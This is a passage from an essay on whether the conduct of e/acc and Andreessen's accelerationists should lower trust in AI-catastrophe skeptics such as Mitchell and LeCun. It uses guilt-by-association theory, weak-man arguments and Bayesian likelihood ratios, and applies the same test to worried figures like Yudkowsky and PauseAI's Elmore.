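Their criticism applies just as well to the split between accelerationists and doomers. Many of the researchers they describe under Ethics think out-of-control AI is very unlikely or impossible, which would make them accelerationists if there were only two camps. But these researchers want strong rules for AI companies and support many of the same policies as their rivals in Alignment. Timnit Gebru, whose institute studies present harms, was among the first people to mock e/acc. Torres, who attacked Pinker for dismissing the dangers of superintelligence, later wrote Truthdig's essay against e/acc.

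Dividing the camps differently can also misclassify people. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* rejects the extinction warnings and says that "boosters" and "doomers" differ less than they seem to, because both proclaim how powerful the technology is. The two groups do say this, but Hinton and Andreessen draw opposite conclusions from it.

Bristow and colleagues worry that sorting people into camps leaves fewer "surprising validators", people whose support for the other side on some point carries weight because it is unexpected. Rao is one. An accelerationist who would dismiss Amodei's call for a slowdown as special pleading might listen to Rao's, unless he already believes that anyone who wants to slow down is a decel.

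## Whether the movements' conduct counts against the skeptics

Melanie Mitchell has no known tie to Andreessen or Verdon. But a reader who has found the manifesto careless and "Accelerate or die" evasive may trust her a little less on learning that she, too, doubts AI will wipe out humanity. Written out in full, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Andreessen and the e/acc founders often argue badly.
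2. The skeptics share their forecast, and some skeptics have campaigned or worked with them.
3. People who choose the company of bad arguers are probably careless too.
4. Skeptics who don't criticise bad arguments for their own view are tolerating them.
5. If skeptics share the movements' funders, or got their opinion from the movements, their agreement isn't independent evidence.
6. A true view should attract good arguments, so the movements' bad ones suggest that their forecast is false.
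7. So readers should trust the skeptics less and think a catastrophe more likely.

The complaint about bad arguments is mostly fair, and LeCun did campaign with Andreessen. The argument's steps about company, silence, dependence and truth are more doubtful. Its conclusion also combines a claim about people with a claim about AI, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the other.

Guilt by association means discrediting a person or claim because of who else holds the view. It needs one more step than an ordinary personal attack, because the objectionable person isn't the one making the claim. A speaker's character can matter when listeners rely on the speaker's word. Aikin (2025, *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments*) says that listeners then judge the speaker's competence, sincerity and fairness. Andreessen's insults would count against Mitchell only if they were evidence about her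 competence, sincerity or fairness, and on their own they aren't.

### Company and silence

Anderson counts associating with crackpots as a sign of irresponsibility, but only when the public generally knows their theories to be baseless, because laypeople can't be expected to recognise less notorious crackpots. The founders' misuse of thermodynamics doesn't meet this standard, since it takes some physics to see what is wrong with it. Cowen gave Andreessen a platform by interviewing him, but Andreessen's views on AI are disputed rather than notoriously baseless. None of the skeptics therefore fails the test as Anderson wrote it.

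Someone could reply that her test is too narrow, and that associating with careless people is a bad sign even when they aren't cranks. That depends on why people associate with them. Campaigners collect signatures from anyone who shares their aim, and many people sign without much thought. In 2008 the organisers of the Oregon Petition, which rejected the scientific consensus on global warming, claimed 31,072 signatures. Anderson reports that *Scientific American* sampled 30 signers who claimed doctorates in climate science. Only one was an active researcher, six said they would no longer sign, and eight said they had signed after an informal evaluation. A signature is therefore modest evidence of the signer's view of the text, and very little evidence that the signer argues like the others on the list.

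Some people who doubt an AI catastrophe have spoken out about the movements. Timnit Gebru mocked e/acc on the day it began, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject utopian views of AI as well as dystopian ones. Others may be silent for innocent reasons. Most researchers never comment on manifestos. Aikin points out that insulting an opponent in front of sympathetic listeners also shows them how they will be treated if they side with that opponent, so an accelerationist who sneers at "decels" is also warning his allies. Careful and careless skeptics both have reasons to keep quiet, so silence is poor evidence of carelessness.

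Selective criticism is better evidence of bias. If a skeptic regularly criticised weak arguments for catastrophe and praised equally weak ones against it, readers would have good reason to doubt his fairness. Pinker has been harsh about people who fear extinction, but he has also criticised AI companies for recklessness.

### Refuting the easiest opponent

A critic who attributes to an opponent something the opponent never said is attacking a straw man. Talisse and Aikin (2006), in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, argued that a critic can also mislead by choosing a weak opponent and treating him as representative of the whole opposition, which is now often called the weak man. The mistake is easy to make, and one philosopher asked in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) whether colleagues commit it in ordinary teaching.

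Scott Aikin and John Casey observe in *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) that a critic who attacks a weak man can describe that opponent's argument with complete accuracy. Someone could quote Andreessen's toaster comparison word for word, refute it, and still leave readers with a false idea of how good the case against catastrophe is.

Readers get that idea partly from what they infer about the critic. Aikin gives the example of people who hear "some S are P" and usually conclude that some S are not, because a speaker who knew that all of them were would have said so. Similarly, readers who see a critic argue against Andreessen may assume that Andreessen is the best opponent available, since an honest critic would have chosen the best.

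Scott Alexander described the wider effects in Slate Star Codex's *Weak Men Are Superweapons* (2014). His main example is an atheist who attacks religion by attacking the Westboro Baptist Church, a tiny American congregation that pickets funerals. The church is real and its conduct is awful, but if people come to see it as typical of religion, ordinary believers have to begin every discussion by explaining that they don't picket funerals. Alexander also thinks that people who have seen a bad argument for an idea demolished become more resistant to better arguments for it. If "AI skeptic" comes to mean an anonymous account with "e/acc" in its name, Mitchell will have a harder time getting a hearing, however good her reasons are.

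The claim that a true view should attract good arguments is partly right, but it applies to the view's best defenders. Andreessen became prominent as an investor and Verdon through widely shared posts, so neither had to win an argument about AI risk first. Other people have made the skeptics' case better.

Any popular view gains poor defenders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of the people who hold a true view can defend it well, and 1% of those who hold a false one. Meeting a poor defender is then almost no evidence against a view, because 98% of a true view's supporters are poor defenders, compared with 99% of a false view's. Meeting a good defender is much stronger evidence for a view, since good defenders are twice as common when the view is true. Leading figures aren't a random sample, so their failures count for a little more, though not much more if they became leaders for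 reasons other than their skill at defending the view.

It is still fair to criticise the movements. Slate Star Codex qualifies the Westboro example by saying that an atheist whose windows the church keeps breaking is entitled to complain, even if other believers find the complaint embarrassing. Likewise, a legislator whom Leading the Future has spent millions to defeat can fairly attack Andreessen's arguments because he is powerful. She goes wrong only if she concludes from his bad arguments that AI is dangerous.

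Andreessen's supporters can make the opposite mistake. Aikin and Casey use "iron man" for an inappropriately strengthened version of somebody's argument. An accelerationist who answers every criticism of the manifesto with Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for expecting AI to spread slowly gives Andreessen credit for their work.

### What agreement is worth

The likelihood ratios introduced earlier can show how shared opinions and ties should affect a reader's conclusions. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a reader starts at even odds that the risk of an AI catastrophe is small. An independent skeptic would call it small 60% of the time if it is, and 30% of the time if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 60/30, or 2, so hearing the skeptic call the risk small raises the reader's probability that it is small from 50% to 67%.

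If a movement's supporters would call the risk small whatever the facts were, their statement is equally likely whether the risk is small or not, so its likelihood ratio is 1. A reader who hears only the movement stays at 50%, and one who has also heard the skeptic stays at 67%.

The movement's opinion would count against the forecast only if its supporters were more likely to call the risk small when it is large than when it is small. Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012), in *Because Hitler did it!*, studied an argument of this kind, that something is bad because Hitler did it. On their approach, Hitler's support for a policy is evidence against it if he was more likely to favour bad policies than good ones, and the strength of that evidence depends on the probabilities involved. In three experiments, people's ratings of how convincing the argument was closely matched what Bayes' rule prescribed.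 In two of them, the prescriptions were based on probabilities the participants gave.

E/acc doesn't seem to be reliably wrong in this way. The founders launched it mainly to cheer up engineers, and would probably have made the same forecast whether or not it was true.

Dependence is a different matter, because it affects how much the skeptic's own statement is worth. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the skeptic merely repeats the movement, and would therefore call the risk small 60% of the time whether it was or not. Then the reader should average the two possibilities:

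if the risk is small: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 60% = 60%

if it isn't: 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 60% = 45%

The likelihood ratio falls from 2 to 60/45, or about 1.33, and the reader ends at 57% instead of 67%. The discount depends on how likely it is that the skeptic is only repeating what others say:

| Chance that the skeptic merely repeats the movement | Reader's probability that the risk is small |
|---|---|
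| 0% | 67% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 25% | 62% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 100% | 50% |

Even a skeptic who certainly repeats the movement only brings the reader back to 50%.

Goldman's general rule is that someone who copies an expert only some of the time can still add no evidence, if he is just as likely to follow the expert when the expert is wrong as when the expert is right. Goldman calls him a "non-discriminating reflector". Someone does add evidence if he reaches the same opinion by a separate route, or if he hears the expert's reasons, looks for objections the expert hadn't considered, and finds that they fail.

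The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that readers who don't know how experts formed their opinions may treat the experts as independent until they have evidence otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field are often influenced by the same third parties. His caution seems right for AI, where nearly everyone reads the same papers and uses the same models.

Pinker and Mitchell, however, can't have got their views on AI from Verdon or from Andreessen's 2023 essays. Pinker set out his in a 2018 book and Mitchell published hers in 2019, both more than two years before anybody tweeted "e/acc". If there was any copying, Andreessen probably copied Pinker, since his claim that AI lacks our evolved drives is close to Pinker's. In that case Andreessen's agreement neither strengthens nor weakens the case for Pinker's opinion.

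The skeptics' independence from the movements doesn't make them independent of each other. Two fully independent skeptics with a ratio of 2 each would take the reader to 80%, and six would take the reader above 98%, which is absurd confidence to get from six opinions. The six share much of their evidence, and anyone who counts them must also count people such as Hinton and Bengio, who think the danger is serious. If a warning from each of those two has a ratio of one half, they cancel out two of the skeptics. Goldman adds that a small group can deserve more weight than a large one if its members are more reliable and more independent, so a reader can't settle the matter by counting the people on each side.

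### When the skeptic has given reasons

Most of the skeptics discussed here have published their reasons, so readers don't have to rely on their word alone. This makes anyone else's conduct matter less.

Dark clouds make it more likely that the pavement is wet. But once you see rain falling on the pavement, the clouds no longer change that probability. Statisticians say that the rain screens off the clouds.

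The movements' conduct might seem relevant because it hints at how other people with the same forecast reason. Once a reader has examined how a particular skeptic reasons, the hint has very little left to add:

P(risk is small | skeptic's argument and record, movements' conduct) ≈ P(risk is small | skeptic's argument and record)

Readers can judge how far to trust LeCun's forecasts about language models by how earlier ones turned out. His mistaken forecast about objects on moving tables is far better evidence than who signed a letter with him.

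A sound argument would also remain sound if a skeptic had taken it from Andreessen, and a reader able to check it wouldn't need to know where it came from. The 57% in the worked example applies only to a skeptic's unsupported opinion.

The screening is rarely complete, because few readers can check a whole argument. They take some of the facts on trust and may not know what the author left out. Hahn, Harris and Corner point out in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that traditional ways of evaluating arguments ignore the reliability of the source, which a Bayesian approach can include. A reader can easily confirm Belrose and Pope's claim that developers can read every number inside a model. Accepting LeCun's claim that engineers will be able to build safe goals into machines nobody has designed yet requires much more trust in his judgement, so his reliability still matters.

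A reader who can't assess the argument has to rely on the speaker's record, interests and connections. The movements' conduct is then relevant if the skeptic got the opinion from them, endorsed what they wrote, or stands to gain from the same outcome. Otherwise, the reader should judge the skeptic by the skeptic's own conduct.

### The same rule for people who warn

Anyone who holds the movements' behaviour against Mitchell would, by the same rule, have to hold the worst behaviour of people who fear an AI catastrophe against Hinton.

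Holly Elmore directs PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international treaty to pause the development of the most advanced AI. Shapira, a member of PauseAI US, interviewed her for his podcast in 2026, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. She called Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had joined Anthropic, a "sellout", and Amanda Askell, another philosopher there, "one of the most egocentric and hubristic people ever". In Shapira's summary, she thinks people who join the AI companies are now "the enemy". He said she had partly persuaded him of this, but he objected to her habit of psychoanalysing people.

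Elmore used insults, but she also gave a reason for her distrust. She thinks people who won't stop a speeding train with no brakes can't be serious about safety. Her remarks about Askell's ego are still no better than Andreessen's about *ressentiment*. She put the chance of catastrophe at 50 to 60%, while saying that she doesn't really think in such numbers. A reader could reasonably give that estimate no weight, but it is no reason to give Hinton's warning less weight, since he didn't get his opinion from her.

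Yudkowsky's overconfidence is a more serious case, because many people got their ideas about AI risk from him. In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, examined his record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Garfinkel argued, among other things, that it would have been unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s to be very confident of a "fast take-off", in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a very short time. He said that the arguments had significant gaps and that later writers had persuaded a number of people to take a slower take-off more seriously, though he wasn't claiming a consensus against a fast one. After commenters offered a more favourable reading of another of Garfinkel's examples, he said he would qualify it or leave it out.

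Yudkowsky has been overconfident about other subjects too. In his book *Inadequate Equilibria* he describes realising, from economics blogs, that the Bank of Japan was making an enormously expensive mistake. He wrote that when the bank changed course, Japan's real output went from a falling trend to 2.3% growth. But output had already grown in both 2010 and 2012, before the bank changed its policy in 2013.

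By the rule for dependence, someone who fears AI only because Yudkowsky does should become less sure after reading this. Someone who has examined his arguments and still finds them convincing has much less reason to. Hinton said in 2023 that he had become alarmed by comparing how digital systems learn with how brains do, so Yudkowsky's record hardly affects his view. The rule may well count against the worried side more than the skeptics, because many of the worried side's arguments come from Yudkowsky, whereas LeCun's and Mitchell's don't come from Verdon.

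Critics of people worried about AI risk have also used guilt by association. Bristow and colleagues describe researchers who use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of movements, including transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism, from which much of the concern about extinction from AI emerged. Some of these researchers claim that all such concern is rooted in eugenics, and that this undermines its legitimacy. Those accused reply that the acronym lumps distinct ideas together, and that trying to prevent a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people who first raised the concern believed. That is a good answer, and anyone who uses it to defend Bengio has to accept the same reasoning for skeptics such as Mitchell.

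A reader could also apply the rule harshly to everybody, discounting anyone who shares a view with somebody insulting, but would then have nobody left to learn from. Bristow and colleagues record insults from several sides. Critics of the extinction warnings have called them a "fetish", and some people who issue the warnings have dismissed worries about biased software as "pet issues".

### A verdict on each tie

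LeCun's signature on the letter to Biden is the strongest tie between the skeptics and the movements, because he endorsed a text that Andreessen's colleague had published. The letter falsely claimed that AI models are no longer black boxes, which should lower a reader's trust in LeCun's public statements on that subject, and slightly in his care generally. Signing it would count against him just as much if Andreessen had never signed.

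The comparable case on the other side is the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. Bengio signed it, and so did Elon Musk, who had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, that same month. Several researchers whose work the letter cited complained that it had misused their findings. Bengio is partly responsible for the text he signed, but not for Musk's motives. Joint signatures can also raise or lower a reader's opinion of a signatory, since somebody who admires LeCun might think a little better of Andreessen.

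Shared commercial interests are a reason to give less weight to a skeptic's unsupported opinion. LeCun and Andreessen shared one through Meta, so readers who wanted an opinion on open models had good reason to ask someone else as well. LeCun's own interest matters most now. He founded a company on the premise that language models are a dead end, so he would have reason to call them one even if Andreessen sold all his shares.

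Ball has an interest in defending the AI plan he helped write at the White House, but working there alongside Sacks doesn't show that he reasons like Sacks. Shapira's chapter list links Ball with OpenAI. If he now works there, that should matter more than his work with Sacks when readers weigh what he writes about regulating AI companies. He also calls himself a techno-optimist, but that label alone shouldn't affect how readers judge his arguments, because it doesn't include a forecast about catastrophe.

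Goldman warns about a bias that is harder to see, in which a whole research community exaggerates its evidence to attract funding. AI researchers as a group have reason to play down dangers that might lead to restrictions, and AI safety researchers have reason to play them up. This possible bias is a better reason to doubt the skeptics than Andreessen's conduct is, but it applies to both sides and readers will find it hard to measure.

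Past funding counts for little here. Andreessen's firm supported an essay series by Rao in 2015, but in 2026 Rao argued for the kind of slowdown that Andreessen had called a form of murder. Belrose reportedly took money from a foundation concerned about AI catastrophe and then put the risk of an AI takeover at about 1%. If anything, disagreeing with their funders makes both slightly more believable.

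Conversations should not count as evidence against a skeptic. Cowen interviewed Andreessen, and Pinker argued alongside Matt Ridley in a debate on whether life will keep getting better. Neither event suggests that the skeptic got an opinion about AI from the other man. Penalising people for such meetings would also discourage exchanges in which they might learn they are wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor, Mitchell, Kaplan, and Belrose and Pope have no known link to the movements except that they also doubt a catastrophe, so the movements' conduct should not lower anyone's trust in them. Readers can hold the skeptics' own mistakes against them, such as Kaplan's comparison of AI with an alien landing.
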